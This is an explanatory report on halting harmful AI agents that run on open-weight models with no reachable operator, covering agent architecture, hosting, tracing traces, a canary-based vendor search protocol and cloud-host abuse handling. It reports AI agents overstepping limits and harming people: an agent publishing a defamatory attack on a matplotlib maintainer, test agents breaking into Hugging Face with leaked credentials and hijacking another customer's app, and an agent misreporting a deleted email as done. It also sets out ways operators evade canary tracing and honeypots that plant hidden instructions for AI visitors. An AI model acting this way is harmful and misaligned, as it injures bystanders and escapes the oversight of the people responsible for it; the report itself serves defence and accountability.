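# Halting harmful AI agents that run on open-weight models with no reachable operator

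## What changes when an agent runs on open weights and nobody answers for it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act over many steps. It can send messages, run programs, browse websites and spend money, with little or no human attention between steps. When an agent does harm, such as spamming strangers or breaking into computers, people usually stop it by asking the operator (the person or organisation that set it running) to switch it off, or by asking the company that serves the model to close the operator's account.

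Both routes can fail when the agent runs on open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and open weights are those a developer has released "for anyone to download and run" (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all published models this way, whereas customers can reach Claude and the main GPT models only through a company's service. Open models are no longer weak. On 3 December 2026 the leading one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models by 93 days on the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). An operator who has downloaded such a model needs nothing more from its developer. If that operator is also anonymous, absent or hostile, a victim's complaint may reach nobody able and willing to act on it.

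The agent can still be stopped, because it needs a machine, accounts, money and a network connection, and other people usually supply most of these.

### The parts of an agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as the underlying model plus whatever gives it basic functions such as memory. Anyone trying to stop an agent needs to divide it more finely into six parts: the weights, the inference server, the harness, the accounts, the money and the network connection.

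The weights are a file that does nothing by itself. The inference server is the program and machine that load the weights, take in text and return text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, on Cal Newport's blog, describes it as a loop of asking, acting and reporting. In each round, the harness combines the agent's instructions, its stored notes and the latest events into one long text and sends it to the inference server. The reply names an action, such as sending an email or running a command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and starts again. A break anywhere in this loop stops the agent until the loop is restored.

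*Agents of Chaos* describes six agents in enough detail to show who controlled each part. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran them for two weeks in February 2026 on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, rented from the hosting company Fly.io. The agents talked to people through the chat service Discord and had ProtonMail email accounts. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus. The researchers who owned the agents controlled the harness and could revoke its permissions. Fly.io could also have switched off the machines, and Discord or ProtonMail could have closed the accounts. The models must have run on other computers, since 20 GB is far too little storage for either.

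Text files on the rented disk held everything that distinguished one agent from another (its persona, instructions and memory), and the agent could rewrite them. OpenClaw could also start a round without a human prompt, either through a "heartbeat", by default every 30 minutes, or through jobs scheduled for set times. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used either and mostly asked their owners for instructions. Still, a harness with a timer will keep calling the model after the owner stops monitoring the agent.

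### How a stop request works when a company serves the model

When an agent runs on a closed model, every round of its loop passes through the model company's servers under somebody's account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) says the company can be expected to hold the input and output text, the time, the session and the account. The company cannot see the operator's machine or what the agent did in the outside world, and the victim sees only the harm, so somebody has to match the harm to the company's records. This is difficult. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic whose agent it was.

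Once the company has found the account, it can easily warn the operator, slow the agent down, or suspend or terminate the account. If it terminates the account, the harness receives an error the next time it sends text and has no action to carry out. The operator doesn't have to agree or be available.

### What open weights take away

An operator can host an open model with little setup. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives one command to install vLLM, a widely used inference program, and another to start the server. The harness then sends its requests to an address on the operator's machine. The server accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a harness built for a commercial service may need little more than a new address.

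Once someone runs a downloaded copy of the model, the developer loses three controls. It cannot ban the account, because there isn't one. It also cannot update the model's refusals. A company that serves a model can retrain it or add a filter overnight, but a downloaded file stays as it was, and its new holder can train the refusals out. The developer must therefore, before release, remove anything it wants to withhold, as Moonshot did when it cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Finally, the developer cannot monitor the agent, because any logs are on the operator's disk. For this reason, Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run entirely on the operator's own infrastructure from the scope of their tracing method.

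Many companies run open-weight models for paying customers, an arrangement known as hosted inference, so an operator using open weights may not be self-hosting. NVIDIA, for example, offers Kimi K3 under its own service terms while noting that it neither owns nor developed the model. Such a host can close an operator's account and keep logs, much as Anthropic or OpenAI can. But while an operator banned by Anthropic loses direct access to Claude, one banned by a Kimi host can get the same model from a competitor the same day.

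An agent that runs on open weights still depends on services other than a model provider. Its machine needs electricity and usually sits in rented space. Providers must agree to give it accounts, and opening them is not always easy for software. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* needed a good deal of human help to open their ProtonMail mailboxes. Payments often pass through firms that must check who their customers are. Each of these services is a chokepoint, because its provider can refuse the agent without asking the operator.

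### Four kinds of operator, four places to run

How much a chokepoint matters depends on who operates the agent, if anyone does. The easiest case is an operator who is anonymous but responsive. Chan and colleagues point out that some online services can tie an action only to a pseudonym, not to a legal person. A pseudonym is enough if the operator reads messages sent to it and did not want the harm. For example, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that floods a website with requests may belong to someone who would be dismayed to hear of it.

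Some agents have an unresponsive operator, who may mean no harm but does not answer. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* kept replying to emails it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. Its owners were watching and fixed the instruction, but if they had been on holiday, the replies would have continued.

A malicious operator wants the agent to cause harm. Asking them to stop it is useless at best, and it tells them that someone has noticed. They will also try to replace any part of the agent that a provider removes.

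The last possibility is that the operator has died, dissolved as a company, or been permanently locked out. *Outlaw Code* imagines bots that run shops, come to own themselves through their own companies, earn more than their server rent, and have no human with administrative access. Even then, the server company could shut them down. This case is hypothetical, and an ordinary abandoned agent stops running when the payment card on file expires. An outsider often cannot tell whether an operator is silent, hostile, or gone, so whoever handles the complaint may have to act before finding out.

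Where the model runs matters just as much. Besides using hosted inference, an operator can run the model on rented machines, on its own hardware, or on hijacked machines, which are computers used without their owners' consent. Krebs on Security (2026) reported one such hijacking, in which an attack on the coding assistant Cline installed an OpenClaw agent on thousands of systems without their owners' agreement.

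| Where the model runs | Anonymous but responsive operator | Unresponsive operator | Malicious operator | Operator gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted inference of an open model** | The operator stops the agent; the inference company can pass on the message | The inference company closes the account | The company closes the account; the operator opens another, there or elsewhere | The company closes the account, or the credit runs out |
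| **Rented machines** | The operator stops the agent; the cloud host can pass on the message | The host suspends the machine | The host suspends the machine; the operator restores a backup with another host | The host suspends the machine, or the rent lapses |
| **Operator's own hardware** | The operator stops the agent, if a message arrives | No outside company can switch off the model; platforms, payment firms and network providers can refuse the agent | As for an unresponsive operator, but the operator works around refusals; police may seize the machine | The agent runs until power, connection or hardware fails, or someone on the premises unplugs it |
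| **Hijacked machines** | The operator withdraws the agent; the machine's owner still has to close the hole | The machine's owner removes the agent | The owner removes the agent; the operator breaks in again or moves to another victim | The owner removes the agent; any copies on other machines stay |

One agent can fall under two of these rows. The rows describe the machine that runs the model, and the harness may run on a different machine, as it did in *Agents of Chaos*. An OpenClaw harness on a hijacked laptop may well be calling a hosted model, in which case both the laptop's owner and the inference company can stop the agent.

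### How much memory the weights need

The operator does not choose freely among the rows. A model has to fit in the memory of the machine that runs it, and the size of the weights follows from simple arithmetic:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. A model with 27 billion of them, stored at 16 bits each, takes 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB. Engineers can round the numbers more coarsely, which is called quantisation and loses some accuracy. At 4 bits the same model takes 13.5 GB. The server also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and needs more when the text is longer or when it handles more requests at once. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB, with room left for working memory, while at 16 bits it needs a data-centre card,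 several smaller ones or an unusually well-equipped desktop.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is about a hundred times larger. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which comes to 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is the relevant one because Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to run with 4-bit weights, according to the *Kimi K3* model card, and K3.1 Pro is the same model after further training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The K3 card lists the compatible hardware as a Dell data-centre server with NVIDIA B300 processors.

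The card also gives the number of parameters K3 uses for each token (a word or fragment of a word), which can mislead readers about how much memory the model needs. K3 is built as a set of 896 "experts" and uses 16 at a time, so each token involves only 104 billion parameters. At 4 bits, those take up 52 GB. But the next token may need different experts, so the server has to keep all 1.4 TB of weights within reach. The smaller number determines only how much calculation each token takes, and the model runs more slowly if an operator leaves most of the weights on a disk.

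The formula also somewhat underestimates the size of real 4-bit models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion) so that they would fit into the available memory. The formula gives sizes of about 336 GB and 500 GB, but the true sizes are larger because both versions keep some layers at 16 bits.

A small open model can therefore run in any of the four places, including a spare room. The largest ones mostly need a data centre, which usually belongs to somebody other than the operator. One argument Chocron and colleagues make for concentrating on hosted models is that even malicious operators use them, because they are the most capable and spare the operator the cost and labour of self-hosting. Open weights have weakened the first reason, but the second remains strong for a model of 1.4 TB. For now, an operator who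 wants the best open model will usually have to run it on hardware that someone else can shut down. Avoiding that usually means settling for a smaller model. The harness needs little more than an ordinary laptop, so it doesn't force this choice.

### Three things "halting" can mean

People who ask for an agent to be halted may want different results. The narrowest is to stop one harm. A mail provider that closes the agent's mailbox ends the spam from that mailbox, and a bank that reverses a payment returns the money. Chan and colleagues call undoing an agent's actions a rollback. None of these measures stops the agent itself from running. In *Agents of Chaos*, someone other than its owner pressed an agent called Ash to delete an email. Ash reset its own mail setup and lost access to its mail, but it kept running and reported in chat that the job was done.

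Stopping the agent means ending the loop itself, and how easily the operator can restart it depends on which part is shut down. If an inference company closes the account, the harness and its memory files survive. Since OpenClaw works with whatever model its user picks, the operator can connect another and continue from the same files. If a cloud host wipes the machine with the harness on it, the memory files are lost too, unless the operator has a backup. A careful operator will have one, since text files are small. A stop lasts only if nobody is both able and willing to restart the agent, so the same suspension can permanently stop an abandoned agent but delay a malicious operator by only an hour.

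The widest aim is to stop all copies of the agent. A copy is another running instance of the same agent, either with its own weights and harness or using another copy's inference server. Unrelated people's instances of the same model don't count as copies. Many people run Kimi for harmless purposes, for example, and nobody needs to stop them. An operator can make copies at will, and agents have copied themselves in experiments, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape by an AI system as hypothetical in October 2026.

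Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which cuts a runaway system off from the infrastructure it depends on, from threat neutralisation, which removes the system before containment is lifted. He argues that responders who skip the second step could face the same threat again, because dormant clones may remain on other devices. He is writing about catastrophes in which whole networks or power grids are shut down, but the same point applies to an agent on a single rented server. A host that suspends one machine contains only the copy on it. The host can't see copies at rival hosts, and would have no authority to stop them if it could. Stopping every copy requires someone who can find all the machines or reach the person who keeps starting the copies.

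## Tracing an agent to someone who can stop it

Someone harmed by an agent rarely knows where it runs. They have only the traces it left, such as a network address in a server log, an account name, a web address, a payment or some text. These traces are weaker evidence than they first seem, but each leads to a company that can identify one of its customers and may be able to act even if the operator never answers.

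### Five traces and where they end

A machine that connects to a server reveals its network (IP) address, and public registries list which company holds each block of addresses. A lookup takes seconds and usually gives the name of a cloud host or internet provider and a mailbox for complaints. Only that company can match the address to a customer, and it needs the exact time of the connection because providers reassign addresses. A match proves that the traffic left a particular machine, but that machine may run only the agent's harness while the model runs elsewhere, or it may be a relay. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent took over someone else's application on the cloud service Modal and worked through it. A lookup of that address would have led to Modal, whose records would have identified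 another victim. Modal could still have closed the relay, but the agent could have looked for a new one.

An account name leads to the platform that issued it. The platform can see the sign-up email, login times and IP addresses the user logged in from, so it can often restart the network trace one step closer to the operator. It can also suspend the account without knowing who is behind it. But a login proves only that someone had the password or access token. OpenAI's agents used credentials that real Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, so tracing those accounts would have led to the wrong people. One agent found 14 such credentials in a single public dataset.

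If the agent has a website with its own domain name, public lookups identify the registrar, the company that sold the name, but often hide the buyer. The registrar knows who paid, or at least what details the buyer gave. This information shows who controls the name but not who controls the agent, and another company may host the site. Many agents don't need their own domain because platforms offer free pages under the platform's name. In that case, the trace leads back to the platform.

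Most cryptocurrencies record payments on a public ledger, so anyone can trace money from the agent's wallet to the next one, but it is hard to tell who owns a wallet. The trace becomes useful when the money reaches an exchange, a firm that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money, because most exchanges must check their customers' identities and can freeze the funds they hold. The trace fails if the money never reaches an exchange, passes through a service that mixes many people's funds, or arrives in an account opened with a borrowed identity.

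The agent's own words are the weakest trace. Some companies adjust their models' word choices to leave a statistical watermark, and researchers can sometimes recognise a model from its answers to chosen questions. Chocron and colleagues point out that both methods identify only the model, not the account using it. That at least tells the victim which company to contact if the model is closed, but it tells them very little if the model is open, because anybody may be running it.

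Investigators can combine these traces with legal orders for customer records. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but they worry about the number of cases, because each one needs its own investigation across several organisations and one operator can run many agents at once.

### MJ Rathbun, an agent nobody claimed

In February 2026, an AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice (Willison, 2026).

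In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the case, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to take part in every new code contribution, and that he had set this task aside for beginners. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, had researched him and written about 1,100 words attacking his character. It later posted an apology, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

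Outsiders could work out a fair amount about the agent. Crustacean emoji on its profile pointed to OpenClaw. Shambaugh asked for help analysing its activity, and Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's public record from GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 continuous hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. Little could be learned from the hours about where its operator lived, because much of the activity was replies to other people and the busy periods probably reflected when American users were awake.

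None of this revealed the owner's name. Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove their claim by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test shows that someone controls the agent without revealing who they are, which is enough to ask them to switch it off.

The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the agent a social experiment. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and they switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it was doing. They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it was published, and that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long.

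Shambaugh could not verify this. He had no record of the agent's actions beyond GitHub, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their part. He put 75% on the agent having written the attack without instruction or approval, 20% on the operator having directed or approved it, and 5% on a human pretending to be an agent. Someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, which would have given the operator a financial motive, but Shambaugh thought opportunistic strangers had more likely launched it. A wallet trace starting from that coin might well have led to someone who had nothing to do with the agent.

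The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. By the time he published the operator's statement, the account was inactive. The case ended because the operator chose to come forward. An outsider can't tell from an inactive account whether the machine is off or whether the operator has started again under another name.

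The operator in this case was missing, but the agent relied on several companies' models, so it was not purely self-hosted. Any of those companies could have closed the operator's account if it had known which one it was. GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its blog, and could have removed them without knowing anything about the operator. Shambaugh treats the self-hosted case as a separate and harder problem. He writes that the major AI companies' safety filters won't help with open models on people's own computers.

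### A company that did not know the agents were its own

In the Hugging Face intrusion, by contrast, a responsible company existed and was willing to stop its agents, but it didn't know that they had attacked anyone. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, citing many thousands of actions spread over a swarm of short-lived machines. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used, or even whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open one without any, so it could not tell whether there was a model company to contact.

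OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI staff to investigate one of their own security tests. They found an outside account where the agents had been storing stolen material, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files from it. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had also found the storage account, as well as the hostname of a software store that OpenAI ran. Its evidence, a log of more than 17,000 events, had therefore contained a pointer to OpenAI. But the matching credentials were the first sign to the two companies that they were looking at one incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July that its models were responsible, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face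 breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that the model had been unknown until then.

Hugging Face had meanwhile protected itself by closing the security holes and rebuilding the affected machines, but this did not stop the agents at their source. On 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, agents in OpenAI's test environment were still taking over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

### Planting a signal for the model company to find

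Two companies found each other in July because they happened to hold the same stolen credentials. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a match on purpose. Someone places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in content the agent is about to read. If a company serves the agent's model, the harness's next request carries the canary to that company, which logs it under the operator's account.

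The protocol involves five parties. The operator controls the agent, which causes the harm. The victim sees the harm and reports it to an authority, which could be a police agency, a platform's abuse team or an infrastructure provider. The vendor is the company that serves the model. Victims do not query the vendor themselves, because searching customers' conversations is open to abuse. The vendor accepts only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis and logs them for audit.

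A search has four steps:

1. The authority works out what the agent reads and puts canaries there. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next and plant canaries in advance, for example on the next machines in a range that it is scanning. A wrong guess finds nothing, but it doesn't incriminate anyone.
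2. The authority notes when the agent read the content and sends the vendor the canaries with a narrow time window around that moment. If several companies might be serving the model, each gets the request.
3. The vendor searches only the sessions that were active in the window. The authority sees nothing of the other customers' conversations.
4. The vendor gets a ranked list of matching sessions and the accounts behind them. It can act against an account itself, or pass the result to the authority for legal action.

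The simplest canary is lexical, meaning an exact string such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a reply to a scam message. The vendor finds it with an ordinary text search. This works if the operator isn't trying to hide, but a program that rewords everything before it reaches the model can remove the string. Software that isn't meant to hide anything may also lose it by summarising a web page or mistranscribing a code spoken over the telephone.

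A semantic canary is a property of the content, such as the mood of a caller, the subject of a conversation or the purpose of a web page. It survives paraphrase, and the vendor detects it with a trained classifier. Many innocent sessions also involve an angry caller, so one property is not enough to single out a session. The authority draws up a long list of *n* fairly common properties, secretly picks *k* of them at random, and works those into the content. The vendor reports a match if it finds at least *m* of the *k* in one session. Even an operator who knows the list, *k* and *m* may not know which properties the authority picked this time.

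### How often the canaries worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the idea on 200,000 synthetic conversations, on pages from a public web archive, and on an agent that tried to break into fifteen practice websites. They did not search any company's real customer logs.

When nobody tried to remove the lexical canaries, the search recovered all of them, both the reference codes in a conversation and the random identifiers in a practice website's responses. A filter meant to strip out anything resembling a tracking code let through 90% of the canaries in filenames, which the agent needed, but only 24% of those in the page's hidden metadata. Filtering also hurt the agent's performance, which fell from 46% of break-in challenges solved without a filter to 27% with the general filter and 9% with one that specifically targeted canaries.

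For semantic canaries, the table gives results with five planted properties. "Rephrasing" means the operator rewrites all incoming text without knowing the list of properties. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knows the list and replaces every property on it that they find. The last column is the false-match rate times 10,000, which gives the expected number of false matches if 10,000 unrelated sessions had been active in the time window.

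| Setting | Matches needed | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False-match rate | False matches in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Break-in attempts | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% | 360 |

In the conversation setting, a false-match rate of 1.5% would give the vendor about 151 matches. Only one session is the right one, so a match picked at random would have roughly a 1 in 150 chance of being the agent, which is too weak a basis for suspending an account. The ranking helps, and so does a stricter rule. Requiring six of nine planted properties lowers the false-match rate for conversations to 0.20%, or 20 in 10,000, but the search then finds only 79.0% of the marked conversations. A large vendor may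 have a million sessions in the window, in which case the same rule would return 2,000 false matches.

The authority could narrow the list by repeating the test with a fresh secret selection. If errors in the two rounds were independent, the expected number of innocent sessions that matched both times would be

10,000 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 0.04

and the agent would match both times in 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%, of cases. Real errors won't be fully independent, because a long and varied conversation tends to match many selections, so 0.04 is a best case. Still, two or three rounds look far more usable than one, provided that the agent keeps talking.

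Evasion is difficult when the operator doesn't know which properties the authority has selected. Suppose the operator can reliably erase 15 of the 30 properties on the conversation list from everything the agent reads, and the authority plants five and needs three to remain. The operator escapes if at least three of the five are among the erased 15, which happens exactly half the time. To be certain of escaping, the operator would have to erase 28 of the 30. The operator could instead drop every conversation that shows too many of the listed properties, but under the stricter rule of six in nine, this would also discard 84.0% of ordinary conversations, which would ruin most scams.

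Targeted rewriting is a more serious threat, since it cut detection in conversations from 96.4% to 19.2%. Chocron and colleagues argue that it damages the agent's work. In a separate run with nine planted properties, rewriting roughly doubled the length of messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in them. But the search still found 84.7% of the marked conversations in that run, so it doesn't show how much damage comes with the much more successful evasion in the table. A romance scammer might also accept losing some names. In the tests on web pages and break-ins, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have helped the classifier. The false-match rate for break-ins is also based on only 150 sessions.

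### Which agents the protocol covers

The protocol covers any agent whose model runs behind a company's service. That includes closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and open models that companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve to paying customers. It excludes fully self-hosted agents, whose only logs are the operator's own. This is true even on a rented server, because a host that rents out bare servers doesn't normally record the text its customers' programs process. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can escape by not using hosted models.

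MJ Rathbun was reachable because it read replies to its code proposals. A maintainer working with GitHub's abuse team could have put a reference code in a comment and had the team send the code to the main model companies to search for. The operator kept switching between companies, so the team would have had to ask all of them, but one match would have been enough to identify an account. If every company had searched and found nothing, that would have been weak evidence of self-hosting. A filter, or a company's refusal to take part, would also produce no match.

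### What behaviour alone reveals

When there are no logs to search, investigators can study only the agent's behaviour. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) review what defenders can learn from it, in a report mainly from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They are fairly hopeful that defenders can recognise when an attacker is an agent, but much less hopeful that defenders can learn whose agent it is.

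The best evidence comes from honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users, so any visit is suspicious. The research group Palisade built one that imitates a poorly protected server and gives visitors two tests. The first is an instruction, hidden in the on-screen text, to run an odd command. Conventional attack software ignores it because it doesn't process language, and a human is unlikely to obey it, but a language model may. The second is timing, because an agent replies much faster than a person can type. By early 2026 the honeypot had logged more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible agents, about one in 1.5 million. Three of them passed both tests. These numbers don't show how common such agents are elsewhere, since most of the traffic was probably automated scanning for easy targets and the tests catch only fully autonomous agents.

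A well-designed decoy can reveal more than an agent's presence. Pauses at decision points suggest that a human is checking the agent's work. The order in which an agent attacks several decoys gives a clue to its goal, and defenders may be able to trick it into disclosing its instructions. An agent's conduct can also hint at its intent. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service used a setting that only simulates the result. To Carreira, the agent looked like it was mapping out what it could do and wasn't trying to break anything. A victim could reasonably use such a finding to decide how urgently to respond, but it doesn't show whom to contact.

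Recognising the same agent a second time is harder. Defenders usually link attacks by shared code or by habits that human attackers repeat. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to vary both, which would make signatures harder to find and outdated sooner. PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, already includes an instruction for Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire source code every hour. Harmful agents can also hide among the legitimate agents that many organisations now use to run their networks.

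One proposed remedy is to give agents verifiable identity codes to present to the services they use. Mittelsteadt and colleagues support the idea for hospitals, banks and other critical infrastructure, but they expect most agents on attacker-hosted models to lack these codes. A service could treat unidentified agents with more suspicion, but that would not help it find their operators.

Attackers who combine open and hosted models are easier to trace than those who rely on open ones alone, though no single company sees the whole attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which splitting malicious coding tasks between an open Llama model and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% when using them separately. They also describe a real campaign against network security devices in which the attacker used an open DeepSeek model for reconnaissance and Claude to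 assess weaknesses and run attack tools. Requests to Claude pass through a hosted service, so the harder part of that campaign left records under an account.

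## Cloud hosts, rented GPUs and hosted open models

When a network trace ends at a cloud host, the host can switch the machine off without the operator's help. It controls the hardware, and its contract almost always lets it cut off a customer who uses it to harm others. But the victim has to persuade the host that the complaint is true and identifies the right customer.

An agent may depend on two hosts. The address in a victim's log usually belongs to the machine with the harness, while the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model may belong to another company, whose address the victim never sees. The harness's host can often find that company by checking its traffic records for an outside address that the machine calls repeatedly. Suspending the inference server stops every agent that relies on it, at least until their operators connect them to another, while suspending the harness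 stops only one agent.

### How a host handles a complaint

Large hosts take abuse reports through a web form or by email. The host that owns an IP address may not know who the customer is, because many hosts sell capacity to resellers, who rent it out under their own names. The host then has to pass the complaint down the chain to the reseller that has the customer's details. The host can cut the connection itself, but this may also cut off some of the reseller's other customers.

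The host needs enough evidence to identify one customer and see what they did. This evidence is the network address, the exact time with its time zone, and either an extract from the victim's log or the complete email with its headers. The complainant doesn't have to show that an AI agent was responsible. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud host, bans customers from attacking other people's systems and from sending unsolicited bulk email, whether a person or a program does it.

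Detailed abuse reports get malicious websites cleaned up faster than brief ones. Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore tested this in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), using websites that were spreading malware in autumn 2011. They sent detailed notices about some sites, brief notices about others and none about the rest. Of the sites with a detailed notice, 32% were clean within a day and 62% after 16 days, compared with 13% and 45% of those with no notice. Brief notices worked about as well as sending nothing. Many of the sites belonged to people who had been hacked and presumably wanted them clean, so a host dealing with a hostile customer may get slower results unless it acts without waiting for the customer.

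The host usually forwards the complaint to the customer and asks for an explanation. If a well-meaning operator has misconfigured an agent, this may be enough. Amazon tells customers to answer an abuse notice within 24 hours and warns that it may otherwise block their machines or suspend the account. A deadline works well against an operator who has stopped paying attention, because the host can suspend the machine without deciding whether the operator meant any harm. It works less well if the agent reads the operator's mail, because the agent could send a plausible explanation within minutes. The host should therefore ask for something a person has to do, such as a telephone call.

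A malicious operator can use the 24 hours to move the agent, and the notice may also reveal who complained. A complainant can ask the host to act first and to withhold their name, but the host decides.

Once the host decides to act, it can do so in minutes. Cutting the machine's network connection is usually the best first step, because it stops the harness from reaching its victims or a model running elsewhere and leaves its files intact. Shutting the machine down also works but erases its working memory. Deleting the machine destroys the agent's instructions and notes, which may be the best evidence of who set it up. Suspending the whole account also stops any spare machines the operator keeps under it.

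The host can save a copy of the disk before deleting anything. Hosts eventually delete suspended machines that nobody pays for, so a victim who wants the evidence kept should say so in the first report. A private complainant can only ask the host to keep it, but authorities in the United States can require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can renew the demand once, while they seek a court order.

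A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, but has not adopted, would let cloud hosts gain an exemption from identity checks by running a programme to detect and stop abuse. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). A notice from a victim or the police would count as a warning sign, and the host could respond by monitoring the account, contacting the customer, changing passwords, suspending or closing the account, or telling the police. It could also decide that no response was warranted.

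The option of changing passwords is meant for customers who are themselves victims. When OpenAI's agents took over an unrelated Modal customer's application in July 2026, permanently closing the customer's account would have punished someone who had done nothing wrong. Modal needed only to stop the application and help its owner lock the agents out.

### What a host can see

A host knows what the customer entered when signing up, how they pay, and when and from which IP addresses they log in. It can measure how much traffic enters and leaves the machine and where it goes. On most rented machines it can also measure how hard the processors are working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, argued that hosts could use such information, most of which they already have, to tell whether a customer is training or running a model and how much computing the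 job has used, without reading any of the customer's data.

The content is much harder to get at. Almost all web traffic is encrypted, so a host watching the connection can see that a machine contacted a mail service but can't read the message. On an ordinary virtual machine, the host's own software runs underneath the customer's and can copy the disk and memory, where the agent's instructions may be stored as plain text. Hosts don't do this routinely, because customers who keep trade secrets and medical records on such machines would leave. On a bare server, where the customer controls all the software, the host may have to take the machine offline to read its disk, which the customer may have encrypted.

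A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change. Some data-centre GPUs now offer one, and an agent running inside it can keep its prompts and any keys it holds secret from its host. The host can still cut the power or the network connection, and it doesn't need to know what the agent was doing if the victim's evidence is good enough.

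### Why a harmful agent looks like an ordinary customer

From the outside, a GPU serving an agent looks like one serving a shop's customer-service chatbot. In both cases, the memory is full of weights, the load rises whenever a request arrives, and small amounts of text go out at all hours. A harness on a cheap rented machine looks like any other script that fetches pages and calls outside services on a timer. Heim and colleagues' measurements could establish that a customer is running a model, but many honest customers run models too.

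Suppose a host has 100,000 GPU customers, 20 of whom run harmful agents, and its detector catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 18 customers running harmful agents and about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct. A host could not suspend customers on that basis, but it could use the flags to decide which complaints to read first.

The rapid growth of legitimate agents makes this worse. Tang and Saadé (2026) point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that service providers have relied on identifying who is acting and what they intend, and that agents make both harder. An agent may now be causing harm while carrying out an honest instruction that a customer gave weeks ago. Tang and Saadé recommend treating an agent's authorisation as something to revise or revoke as its behaviour changes. A host could apply the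 same idea by limiting a suspicious machine's outgoing connections while it waits for the customer to reply. This harms an innocent customer much less than a suspension, though it could still halt their business for a day.

Some harmful behaviour shows up in traffic records. A machine that tries to connect to thousands of strangers' servers in an hour is probably scanning for weaknesses, and a host can spot this without a complaint. An agent that writes defamatory blog posts or sends a few dozen fraudulent messages a day leaves no such pattern, so the host has to wait for a victim to report it.

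### Companies that serve open models

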